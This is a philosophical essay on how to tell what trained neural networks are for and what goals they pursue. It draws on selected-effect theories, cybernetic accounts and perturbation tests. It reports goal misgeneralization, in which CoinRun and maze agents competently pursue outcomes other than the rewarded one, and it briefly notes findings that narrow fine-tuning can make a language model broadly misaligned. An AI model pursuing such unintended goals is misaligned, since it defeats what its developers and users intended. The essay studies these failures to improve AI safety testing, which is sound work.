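Millikan is surely right that nothing so complex has ever come about by accident. The probability of a random file matching a network with a million 16-bit weights is 1 in 2 to the power of 16 million. But the improbability of an accidental match does not address the case of the supervised copy, which engineers can at least approximate whenever they like.

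### What history adds to a prediction

Two networks with the same weights and inputs produce the same outputs, apart from any randomness in how they run. Predicting their behaviour therefore doesn't require knowing which of them has a goal in Butlin's sense. If developers replaced a dangerous agent with a perfect copy trained by supervised learning, the copy would have no goal by his account, but it would be just as dangerous.

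Training history is still useful as evidence, because nobody can test a network in every situation. If we know that training rewarded an agent for results several steps later, we can expect it to give up a small gain now for a larger one later. We can also guess where an imperfect copy of the agent will go wrong. If the copy's training data contains only the states that a skilled agent visited, one small mistake may take it to a state that the data doesn't cover. The original agent probably made many such mistakes during training and learned to recover from them.

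Evidence from training history is weakest in situations that training never covered. On Butlin's account, the maze agent trained only with red doors acts for the sake of reward. That suggests it will go to a blue door if the reward is there, but we could not tell even from a complete record of its training whether it will go there or to a red object.

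## Testing what a network or its parts were selected for

Selection can favour a feature that did nothing to help. *From Toys to Games* (Luque 2016) describes a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober used to make this point. Balls of different sizes and colours start on the top shelf of a container, and each shelf has narrower holes than the one above. When someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. There has been selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because size let them through. Theories of selected effects tie functions to selection *for*, so a test of function has to rule out effects that only accompanied what was selected for.

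Sober's toy sorts the balls without changing them. Luque objects that selection need not filter anything out. In his computer game, a blue ball makes two copies of itself in each generation and a red ball makes one. No ball disappears, but blue balls soon fill nearly the whole screen, so there is selection for blueness without a filter. Gradient descent is even less like the toy, since it alters a single network. But Sober's distinction still applies because it is about causes. We can ask whether a feature of the network helped to lower the loss or only accompanied something that did.

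By-products are to be expected in networks, because the same weights take part in many behaviours. Suppose B(w) measures a behaviour that the loss L(w) takes no account of. One step of gradient descent changes it by about

−η ∇B(w) · ∇L(w).

If two behaviours depend on some of the same weights, training usually strengthens or weakens one of them, B, even though B makes no difference to the loss.

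Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found what looks like a by-product. They fitted a model to the agents' choices and estimated that training on diamonds also made circles more attractive, with an increase a little over a third as large as the one for diamonds. No agent had met a circle in training, so going to circles can't have earned any reward. Language models may have by-products too. Brown and Young cite Betley and colleagues' finding that further training on a narrow task can make a language model misaligned much more broadly.

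### Four tests of function

The etiological account suggests at least four ways to investigate what training kept a behaviour or a part for.

| Test | What the tester varies | What the tester measures | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The training cases, so that two effects no longer coincide | Behaviour of the newly trained network | The behaviour goes with one effect and not the other |
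| Ablation | One part of the network, by removing or silencing it | Loss on the training data | The loss rises in the cases where the supposed function matters |
| Checkpoints | The stage of training, using saved copies of the network | The part's strength and its contribution | The part grew while the supposed function was lowering the loss |
| Influence functions | How much one training example counts | Estimated change in a behaviour | The examples that most promote the behaviour are ones where the supposed function helped |

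Retraining comes closest to answering Sober's question, because it changes a possible cause and lets selection run again. For the maze agent that learned with red doors, developers could train new agents with doors of many colours and add red objects that earn no reward. If the new agents head for doors of any colour, rewarding agents for reaching doors is enough to make them seek doors when colour doesn't predict reward. The developers should repeat this from several sets of random starting weights, since a single run may be a fluke. Retraining a large network is expensive. It also produces a different network, so the results are evidence about the training process and only indirectly about the original agent.

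In ablation, a tester takes the original network and sets the activity of some units to zero or to their average over many inputs. Using the average is usually less disruptive. If ablating a group of units in AlexNet raised the loss only on pictures of pandas, we would have some reason to think the group is for recognising pandas. The test should use training data, because a part's function depends on the examples that shaped it.

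Ablation, which silences a group of units and measures the change in loss, can understate or overstate the group's role. If another group does the same job, the loss may not change, although training strengthened both. Silencing a group can also put later parts of the network into states that never occurred in training, and the loss then rises for reasons unrelated to the group's function. And ablation measures what a group contributes now, which may differ from what led training to strengthen it.

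Checkpoints, copies of the weights that developers save at intervals, help with this last problem. But it is not enough to show that a weight was helping while it grew. In plain gradient descent, one step changes the weight wᵢ by −η ∂L/∂wᵢ, and this lowers the loss by about

η (∂L/∂wᵢ)²,

which is never negative. To a first approximation, then, every change to every weight helps. It is more informative to divide up the loss. If Lₖ is the loss on one kind of case, such as pictures of pandas, the same change lowers it by about

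η (∂L/∂wᵢ)(∂Lₖ/∂wᵢ).

If the calculated contribution to a weight's growth is large for pandas and near zero for everything else throughout the period when the weight was growing, then the weight grew because of pandas. In practice, developers use more complicated update rules and save only occasional checkpoints, so the calculation gives an estimate.

Influence functions apply similar reasoning to single examples. They estimate how a behaviour f(w) would change if one training example z counted slightly more. Per unit of extra weight, the estimate is

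−∇f(w) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w),

where L(z, w) is the loss on that example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in each direction. For a large network it is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum, which may not be true. A tester can check the estimate by removing the most influential examples and retraining. In reinforcement learning there is a further difficulty, because the agent's own actions produce its training examples, and removing one would have changed those that followed.

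Influence functions rank whole examples, not the features within them. If two features appear together in every example, the ranking can't show which one mattered.

### The CoinRun agents

In a well-known experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game with this problem. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only points available, and ends the episode. Software generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

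The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and crossed gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new situations competently pursues an outcome that coincided with the training objective only during training. It differs from an ordinary failure to generalize, in which the agent gets stuck or dies, and from a badly chosen reward, because here the developers rewarded exactly what they wanted.

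An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline to judge whether it is aiming for the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would collect a coin that it couldn't see. Their agents missed the coin less often than such an agent would, even when every training level had the coin at the end. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The study plausibly attributes the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and reports that the agent moved past the coin.

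Langosco and colleagues also did the retraining test. They trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. Even a 2 per cent share made the agents go for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, then varied the size of the area where the coin could appear instead of how often it was placed at random. An agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

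Slightly varying the goal's location during training may not stop an agent from relying on that location. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and these agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese could appear anywhere within a small region around the corner during training, the agents still used location as a guide. They stopped only when the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, since going to the corner no longer earned the reward every time.

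The retraining results show that the coin's position in training made the difference. It is less obvious what the original agents' behaviour was selected for. Touching the wall at the end of the level resembles the green colour of Sober's balls, because it tended to go with the reward but the reward would have come without it. Running right, however, helped cause the reward by getting the agents to the coin, so there was selection for running right as well as for reaching the coin.

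### Flies, or small dark moving things

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar case. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and in its natural habitat such things are mostly flies. Philosophers disagree about what the visual state that triggers the snap represents, given what the frog's visual system is for. Jerry Fodor argued that if flies and small dark moving things always coincide where frogs live, we can equally well say that the system is for detecting either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the usual reply is that "selection for" is a causal notion, so it can separate features that always occur together if only one of them helped.

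Shea accepts this reply up to a point. The prey's being small and black does nothing to keep a frog alive, so the snap is not for catching little black things. But he thinks "fly" and "flying nutritious object" explain the frog's success equally well, and he is willing to leave open which of them the frog's visual state represents.

Karen Neander raised a harder problem, which doesn't depend on features coinciding. Selection often favours a trait for a chain of effects. In her example, some antelopes have altered haemoglobin that takes up more oxygen. This lets them move to higher ground with richer summer pasture, and the better diet improves their health and their chances of reproducing. Each of these effects contributed to the trait's selection. Likewise, the frog got fed by responding to small dark moving things, so neither the responding nor the feeding is a mere side effect.

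Philosophers disagree about what the frog's visual state represents. Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the visual system can't respond to nutritional value and so can't have been selected for doing so. On Millikan's theory the state represents frog food, and Manolo Martínez argues that it represents something like "fly". More recently, Bergman has defended leaving the frog's case indeterminate, arguing that this indeterminacy resembles ordinary vagueness and need not extend to human beliefs.

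Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes a popular argument that the mechanism that makes frogs snap at small dark things is for detecting flies. If small dark things had not been flies, frogs would not have evolved to snap at them, and if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles instead. Goode and Griffiths objected that the same reasoning would show that every animal represents only "fitness-enhancing things", because if flies had done nothing for frogs' fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did. Artiga thinks both the argument and the objection misapply Sober's distinction.

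Researchers can retrain a network under different conditions instead of imagining a different past. When Langosco and colleagues moved some of the coins, training produced agents that went to coins. By the popular argument's standard, the original agents' behaviour was therefore for reaching the coin. But Goode and Griffiths's objection also applies to networks. If the developers had rewarded something else, training would presumably have produced agents that went to that instead. By this reasoning, everything reinforcement learning produces is for getting reward, so we learn nothing about any particular agent.

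CoinRun also involves a chain of effects, in which running right led to the coin and the coin brought the reward. An agent that runs past the coin is failing at its function if the behaviour is for reaching the coin, but fulfilling it if the behaviour is for running right. Deciding which function the behaviour has would not change what we expect the agent to do in the next level.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents kept pursuing a step toward the reward after it had stopped being useful. The agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests was rewarded. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had a function in training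 because it led to open chests, but knowing that function would not have let anyone predict how the agents would treat spare keys.

Knowing every effect that was rewarded in training may not be enough to predict what an agent will do. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line at random places in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Training had rewarded yellowness and line shape equally, but the agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding mazes where the line blocked the way to the gem.

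Two parts of one agent can also learn different things from the same rewards. The training method for CoinRun uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. To compare the two parts, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate typically peaked when the agent was just short of the wall, but the actor kept going through the wall in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to predict reward at the wall, but neither had learned to look for the coin.

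### Predicting preferences from training

The yellow line and the gem show that reward history can leave a choice open, but such choices may still follow regular patterns. Brown and Young looked for patterns in 298 agents with known training histories. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small, randomly generated mazes. Some then trained on a different object, and some had a distracting object in the maze that earned no reward. The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, including colours and shapes new to it, for 100 episodes per pairing, and recorded which object it reached first in each episode.

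The agents mostly had consistent preferences between objects, although nothing in training required this. For each agent, the researchers used three-quarters of the pairings to score the objects, then used the scores to predict its choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right about 90 per cent of the time. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents often still favoured features that the first stage had rewarded after the second stage stopped rewarding them.

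Brown and Young's predictive model gives each colour and shape a value, which changes during training. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises v towards a fixed target T. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, each of the object's two features gains

(T − v)/2.

Suppose T is 1 and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 0.5 each. If the second stage uses a red ring, the ring is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so red and ring gain only 0.25 each. Red ends at 0.75, cross at 0.5 and ring at 0.25. The agent now values a red cross at 1.25 and a red ring at 1, so it prefers the cross even though its latest training was all about the ring. The model turns these values into probabilities. The chance of reaching object a before object b is

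exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. This gives about 48 per cent for the cross, 38 for the ring and 14 for neither. The real agents showed the same tendency: when two stages shared a feature, they came to value that feature more and the new one less.

The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for every agent. They allow some features to be easier to learn than others, and let training on one feature affect the value of another, as with diamonds and circles. The researchers measured fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

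D = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the observed frequency of each outcome and q the predicted one. D is zero when the two match. For training histories held out of the fitting, the average was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating all three outcomes as equally likely. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the two-stage agents fairly well, at 0.185 against 0.378. When the researchers fitted the model to all the data, it picked the preferred object in 79 per cent of clear cases, not counting episodes that ended without either object.

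Earlier training matters, since a version of the model that used only the last stage did much worse on the full data, at 0.204 against 0.151. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, at 0.153. This is surprising because the researchers found that order had strong effects when the two stages shared a feature. They accept that their model may not fully capture those effects. They also used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent once.

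These predictions require more than training history. Brown and Young had to watch many trained agents choose between objects before they could estimate which features such networks learn most easily, because the rewards did not contain that information. Someone would have to collect it again for a new kind of network.

The agents' choices also do not show how they get to an object. An agent that usually reaches red crosses first may be pursuing them, or it may have learned a set of responses that normally lead there. Retraining and the other tests of function can show that training kept the agent's behaviour because it led to red crosses, but this could be true in either case. A tester could check whether the agent is now pursuing the cross by blocking its path or moving the cross while the agent is on its way.

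## Goals as recovery from disturbance

Blocking an agent's path can reveal a goal only if having a goal involves getting back on course, as it does on the cybernetic account. That idea came partly from wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the current state and a target.

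Wiener and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which classified behaviour by how a system's output relates to its input and deliberately ignored how the system is built inside. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the system reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A machine can be useful without being purposeful in this sense. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement leads to no final condition. A gun can shoot at a target or at random, but a torpedo that steers towards its target is purposeful because reaching the target is part of how it works.

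### Control by error

The torpedo works by negative feedback. In any feedback system, some of the output returns as input. Positive feedback adds to the original signal, as in some electrical amplifiers. With negative feedback, the system's remaining error, meaning the difference between its present state and the goal, controls what it does next and so tends to shrink. Take a thermostat set to 20 degrees:

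1. Someone opens a window, and the room cools to 18 degrees.
2. The thermostat's sensor cools too, which closes a switch and starts the heater.
3. The heater warms the room, including the sensor.
4. When the sensor reaches 21 degrees, the switch opens and the heater stops.

The thermostat has no information about the window. It would respond the same way to a cold night or a draught under the door, because all three lower the temperature at its sensor.

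Many controllers respond more strongly to larger errors. Imagine an air conditioner that can heat and cool, and that at each step changes the temperature by k times the error e. The error after one step is

(1 − k)e.

If k is 0.5, an error of 4 degrees shrinks to 2, then 1, then 0.5. If k is 2.5, every correction overshoots, and the error grows from 4 to −6, then 9, then −13.5. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine with this fault that tries to hit a moving light but swings more and more widely until it misses. They compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

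Some purposeful behaviour has no feedback while it is under way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct the movement by what it sees, so it misses if the frog jumps after the strike begins.

### Nagel's conditions

Philosophers soon looked for a description of goal-directed behaviour that did not depend on a particular mechanism. In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff sought a single account covering human agents, organisms without intentions and machines. In 1953 R. B. Braithwaite based his account on plasticity. Behaviour is plastic if it would end in the goal under more than one set of conditions inside and outside the system.

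Ernest Nagel gave the best-known version in 1961 and defended it again in 1977. He required both plasticity and persistence, and added that the variables that compensate for one another must be independent. His conditions are easiest to state for a system with two parts. Let a and b be the states of the parts, and let G be the set of pairs (a, b) in which the goal holds. The system starts at (a₀, b₀), which is in G. It is goal-directed towards G if:

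1. There is a range K of other values of a that would take the system out of G if b stayed the same. For every a₁ in K, (a₁, b₀) is not in G.
2. Whenever a changes to some a₁ in K, this causes b to change to a value b₁ such that (a₁, b₁) is in G.
3. The laws of nature alone do not fix b at a given moment once a is fixed. Any value of one could occur with any value of the other if the parts were not connected as they are.

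The same conditions can cover changes in *b* that *a* compensates for, and a third variable can represent the surroundings. For Nagel, goal-directedness comes in degrees because a system may compensate for a wider or narrower range *K*.

Blood that is 90 per cent water stays that way as long as water enters and leaves it at the same rate. Suppose both rates are 2 millilitres a minute, and a long drink raises the rate of entry to 5. If water kept leaving at 2, the blood would become more and more dilute. Instead the kidneys extract water faster, for a while at more than 5 millilitres a minute to remove the surplus, and then at 5 for as long as the extra water keeps coming. When sweating makes water leave faster, the muscles release more water into the blood to match the loss.

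Nagel illustrates independence with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread apart as a steam engine speeds up, reducing its supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can go with any spread of the arms. Only the connection makes one depend on the other. According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel accepted that independence is relative to the laws we know, and regarded this as an honest admission about the state of science.

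*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines a disturbance as something that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. By this definition, a tailwind that carries a falcon towards its prey is not a disturbance. So a tester who moves an agent around at random has to separate the moves that put it off course from those that don't.

None of these conditions depends on what a designer wanted. Tugby recalls Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 point that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even though its designer did not intend this. The cybernetic account therefore applies easily to goal misgeneralization. If an agent was trained to reach doors but reliably reaches red objects despite interference, then reaching red objects is its goal.

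### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl, like Flint's ball in a valley, is plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel worried that counting such things would make nearly every process goal-directed and the term useless, so he added the independence condition to exclude them. He thought that the laws of motion, rather than a mechanism like the governor, link the forces that push the ball away to those that bring it back.

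It is hard to say which variables have to be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), Bedau tried six versions of the condition and found counterexamples to all of them. If the system only needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the band's length varies with the temperature. If it needs two independent forces that restore the goal, the pendulum still qualifies once it has a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the two restoring forces to be coordinated would wrongly exclude the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the water level and not to each other. And if the restoring forces have to be independent of the disturbance, no working goal-directed system qualifies, because compensating for a disturbance means matching the forces to it.

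Nagel's later answer was that the match has to result from how the system is put together. But the ball's return also depends on how its system is put together, since the ball would no longer come back to the same place if the bowl were smashed. This counterexample also applies to the third condition in the list above. Bedau finally considers requiring a complicated causal connection between disturbance and response. He imagines linked pendulums with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, and this system still has no goal.

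Some philosophers require negative feedback instead, which the ball lacks. This requirement is more promising, but a system with feedback can recover in the same pattern as one without it. The force on a ball grows with its distance from the bottom, at least near the bottom, just as a controller's response grows with the error, and the same equation can describe both. The difference is that the thermostat has a separate part that registers the error. Cutting the wire from its sensor stops the recovery but leaves the room and heater intact, and none of Bedau's pendulums has a comparable wire.

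Bedau concludes instead that goal-directedness also requires value. If a creature had a ball-in-bowl organ that helped it keep its balance, the ball would move as before but would belong to a goal-directed system, because its movement would benefit the creature. The same would be true if someone used a ball and bowl to check whether a table was steady. This may explain our intuitions about balls and kidneys, but it is a poor criterion for AI safety. Suppose an agent persistently seeks an outcome that is useless or harmful to everyone. Unless the agent has interests of its own, Bedau's criterion implies that it has no goal, even though people worry about this sort of agent.

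One could also accept that the ball is goal-directed to a very low degree, as Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have done for a magnetic compass. In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel remarks that before Newton people regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he leaves open whether the distinction always has an objective basis. Okasha goes further, suggesting that goal-directed processes may have little in common except that they remind us of someone trying to do something. Learning how a tadpole becomes a frog, for example, tells us nothing about how a salmon finds its home stream.

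That doubt matters less for a network than for biology. Whether an agent will return to its course after someone moves it is a question about its future behavior, and the answer does not depend on what the agent reminds us of.

### An empty mousehole

A cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. The philosopher Israel Scheffler used this example in 1963 to show what is wrong with defining goals by success. The cat can't be guided by feedback from a mouse, or reach one by several routes, because there is no mouse. Yet it seems to be trying to catch one. Okasha mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up, which raises the same problem.

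One reply is that the feedback comes from a representation of the goal inside the system. Frederick Adams suggested in 1979 that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature, even if the room never reaches it. Tugby doubts that such simple devices literally represent anything. Okasha still thinks an inner representation is the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common, though he is not sure that all of them have one. This reply removes much of the account's original appeal, which was that an observer could find out a system's goal without looking inside it.

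The other reply is that the cat *would* chase a mouse if one appeared. But as Scheffler pointed out, it would also go for a bowl of cream. Its crouching fits both, so if neither ever appears, we can't tell from its behavior which it is waiting for.

Systems that always fail cause similar trouble even when the target exists. The badly damped machine swings wider and wider around the light, so it never returns to its course. According to Tugby, the philosopher Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that regularly misses slightly and only wounds its victims, so that, judged by results, the bird's goal is to wound. Similarly, if a badly trained agent always died at the first obstacle, a tester who looked only at where it ended up might conclude that it was trying to reach the obstacle.

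Success is also hard to interpret, because the same behaviour can lead to many outcomes at once. When a CoinRun agent runs to the end of a training level, it gets the coin, touches the wall, ends the episode and travels as far right as it can. Moving the coin and making the wall permeable each ruled out some of these outcomes as possible goals, but a change can do this only if it stops the outcomes from all occurring together.

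Even a thermostat can be misdescribed in this way. It keeps its sensor near 20 degrees, not necessarily the room. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the heater stays off while the room gets cold. A tester who only opened windows would miss this, because the sensor and the room would warm and cool together.

Okasha concludes that the cybernetic account has arguably failed as a definition. No version can at once exclude the ball, identify a single goal and allow for goals that a system never reaches. He adds that people often drop one aim for another, so persistence doesn't describe even human purposes well. But he also objects that Nagel tends to treat how we find out that something is goal-directed as though it settled what goal-directedness is. The same distinction helps defend disturbance tests, because recovery may be good evidence that a network is pursuing an outcome even if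 pursuing an outcome does not consist in recovering.

Some of these objections also apply to Flint's definition of an optimizing system. Flint counts the ball as such a system, so it is a counterexample only for someone who thinks every optimizing system has a goal. Failure is a more serious problem for the definition. A room that contains a waiting cat but no mouse has no tendency to end up with a caught mouse, so it is not an optimizing system with that target, even if the cat is trying to catch one. The same goes for the machine that swings away from the light.

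Several outcomes at once are less of a problem for Flint, because his target is a set of configurations rather than a description of them. If keeping the light low and staying safe from fish coincided throughout the basin, they would be the same target. But one set can lie inside another. For example, a ball that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl has also come to rest in its lower half. Flint's preference for small targets favours the bottom, but does not determine how narrowly to define it.

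### Fields and self-maintenance

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock's more recent account looks beyond the pattern of recovery and locates the source of direction outside the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a system behaves in a goal-directed way because it sits inside a larger field that directs its activity without fully determining it. In an embryo, for example, a gradient of gene expression directs the cells within it. The theory also covers non-biological systems, and García-Valdecasas objected in 2025 that it is too permissive to make sense of biological purpose.

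During training, the nearest thing to such a field is the loss, whose slope gives a direction of change from almost any setting of the weights. That field disappears when training stops. A maze still affects where a trained agent goes, but two agents in the same maze can head for different objects, and the difference must come from their weights. A field theorist could reply that fields direct behavior without determining it. Even so, comparing the agents would tell us more about which object each one is after than studying the maze would. García-Valdecasas's complaint is easy to share, since gravity and the bowl could count as a field for the ball.

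Organisational accounts focus instead on whether the system's internal workings maintain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these accounts hold that a part has a function if it helps maintain the organisation of the whole, which in turn keeps the part in existence. The heart, for example, circulates the blood that feeds the body, including the heart's own cells. If we extend the idea from functions to goals, an organism's basic goal is to stay in states in which it can keep existing.

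Present networks do not maintain themselves. AlexNet's answers do not repair its weights or supply its computer with electricity. A company may keep a network running because its answers are useful, but then the company does the maintaining. An agent that paid for its own computing and restored its weights after damage would come much closer to maintaining itself. Organisational accounts therefore imply that neither present networks nor homing missiles have goals in this sense. This is a reasonable way to distinguish machines from organisms, but a homing missile still follows its target, and a game-playing agent still heads for the end of the level.

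### A classifier, an agent and a training run

AlexNet gives the label "panda" to many different pictures of pandas, which looks a little like plasticity. But if smudges on a picture lead it to answer "bus", nothing in the network detects the mistake. Its single pass is more like the snake's strike than the torpedo's course. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it towards an endpoint. Nagel replied that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but isn't persistent. Similarly, AlexNet's weights control its output much as a program does, but that isn't enough to give it a goal.

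Some compensation could still occur within a pass. If a tester silenced a few units and later units changed their activity in a way that preserved the right label, part of the network would meet Nagel's second condition to a small degree. If the label survived only because other units were already doing the same job, the network would merely be robust, like a table that stays up after losing one of its six legs.

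A game-playing agent can meet the conditions more fully, because its moves change the screen and the screen affects its next move. If a tester moves a CoinRun agent back towards the start, the new screen shows where it is, and a competent agent can set off to the right again. Its position and its moves are independent in Nagel's sense, because any move could occur at any position if the screen were disconnected from the network. On the cybernetic account, the agent's goal is whatever it keeps moving towards despite such interference, which in this case is the end of the level and not the coin. The tester also needs to check that the game itself isn't producing the result, since on a steep slope even an agent that pressed buttons at random would end up at the bottom.

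Training itself also recovers from disturbance. It can start from many different random weights and arrive at a low loss, and if someone alters a few weights halfway through, later steps usually bring the loss down again. This is negative feedback in quite a literal sense. With a squared error (y − t)², where y is the network's output and t the correct value, the slope with respect to y is

2(y − t),

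so the correction is proportional to the error. Training can also overshoot as the air conditioner did. In Flint's program for finding the square root of two, each step multiplies a small error by about 1 − 16η, so if the step size η is above 1/8, the estimate moves further from the answer each time. What training returns to is a low loss and not any particular set of weights, since after a disturbance it may settle on different ones.

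By Nagel's standard, a training run therefore has a goal, at least to some degree, even when the classifier it produces has none. The system that recovers from disturbance is the network together with its data, its loss and the rule that updates its weights. If someone alters AlexNet's weights after training, nothing changes them back, and the network keeps making whatever mistakes result. A CoinRun agent with fixed weights cannot repair them either, but it may still reach the end of the level when someone moves it.

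## Perturbation tests on trained networks

A tester picks a candidate outcome, disturbs the agent's path to it, and measures how well the agent recovers. The tester needs to compare the result with chance, because an agent that presses buttons at random will sometimes move toward the outcome. A measure from biology and a test from psychology both include this comparison and can be adapted to networks.

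### Persistence and plasticity as numbers

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, define persistence as a system's bias towards a goal beyond what chance would produce. Suppose the system makes N moves, of which G bring it closer to the goal, and a randomly moving system would get closer with probability R on each move. Then persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

P is 1 if every move goes towards the goal and 0 if the system does no better than chance. R depends on the surroundings. It is 0.5 on an open line, but at the edge of a grid, perhaps only one of three possible moves leads closer, so R is 0.33. In a corner, every possible move may lead closer, and P is then undefined because even a system that was seeking nothing would have to approach the goal.

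For plasticity, Lee and McShea look at how starting distance affects the length of the path. They plot the typical path length against the starting distance, fit a line with slope S, and calculate

Q = 1/S.

If a system always takes the shortest route, each extra metre of distance adds one metre of path, and Q is 1. If it adds four metres, Q is 0.25. Earlier philosophers had asked only whether a system could reach its goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea point out that even a random walk eventually does so in one or two dimensions with no boundaries.

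They tried both measures on the bacterium *E. coli*, using recordings of cells in a channel with more of an attractive chemical at one end. *E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by random turns, and its runs last longer when the concentration is rising. In one stretch of the channel, 14,329 of 27,560 half-second movements (52 per cent) went up the gradient, so P was only 0.04. Most other stretches gave similar values. Plasticity was 0.71 for one arbitrary finishing line and 0.50 for another further up the gradient.

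In the other demonstration, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid. Over 40 searches, the person first felt the warmth at an average distance of about 4 grid units. Between 1 and 2 units from the source, 89 of 136 moves (65 per cent) brought the finger closer, compared with 38 per cent expected by chance, so P was 0.44. At 8 to 9 units, P was 0.09. Plasticity was only 0.18, because each extra unit of distance added between five and six steps.

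Lee and McShea set no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed. They designed the measures for systems that people already agree have goals, and they warn against reading much into the difference between the bacteria and the person, because the two faced very different tasks. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. Someone who zigzags towards a goal in tiny steps is persistent without being plastic, while someone who mostly drifts but occasionally heads straight for the goal may be plastic without being persistent.

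The plasticity figures for the bacteria may be too high, although Lee and McShea see no reason to expect a systematic error. The figures include only cells that reached the finish line while the camera was following them. A slow, winding path is more likely to be cut short if it starts far away, and leaving out such paths makes the fitted line less steep. A tester working with networks can allow more time and report failures separately.

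Lee and McShea treat every position in these experiments as one where a disturbance might have left the system, although nobody pushed the bacteria or the person off course. This works for a network whose next action depends only on the current screen. An agent with memory may behave differently at a position if someone has just moved it there, so the tester has to move it and observe what it does.

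### The test for the controlled variable

The psychologist William Powers developed perceptual control theory, according to which organisms act to keep their perceptions close to internally specified values. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, describes the theory's main experimental method, the test for the controlled variable. The tester guesses which variable a system is controlling, applies disturbances that should change it, and checks whether it changes less than expected. The tester rejects the guess if the variable changes freely, but if it stays steady, tries other disturbances before tentatively accepting the guess.

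Marken gives the example of a beaver that builds a dam, perhaps to silence the sound of flowing water. A tester could check this guess by playing the sound through a loudspeaker. If the beaver piled material around the speaker until the noise stopped, the guess would pass the test. No one had systematically run this test on dam-building when Marken wrote, though some observations suggested that beavers do control the noise.

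An invented example shows the arithmetic. An agent steers a simulated boat in gusty wind, and the tester suspects that it is controlling the boat's sideways position x. This position is the sum of a displacement d due to the wind and a displacement o due to the steering. Over a long run, d has a variance of 16 and o has a variance of 15. If the steering had nothing to do with the wind, the variances would add, and x would have a variance of

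16 + 15 = 31.

The tester observes a variance of 1 instead of the expected 31. The difference comes from the covariance of d and o, which must be (1 − 31)/2 = −15. The correlation is therefore about −0.97, so the steering almost exactly opposes the wind. *Nature of Control*, a demonstration in which people track a target with a cursor, measures stability as the ratio of expected to observed variance, which here is 31.

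If the agent left the rudder alone, the variance would be 16, so an observed variance of 20 would be lower than 31 but worse than doing nothing. The tester should also hide the boat's sideways position from the agent. If the agent steers by that position, the variance should rise.

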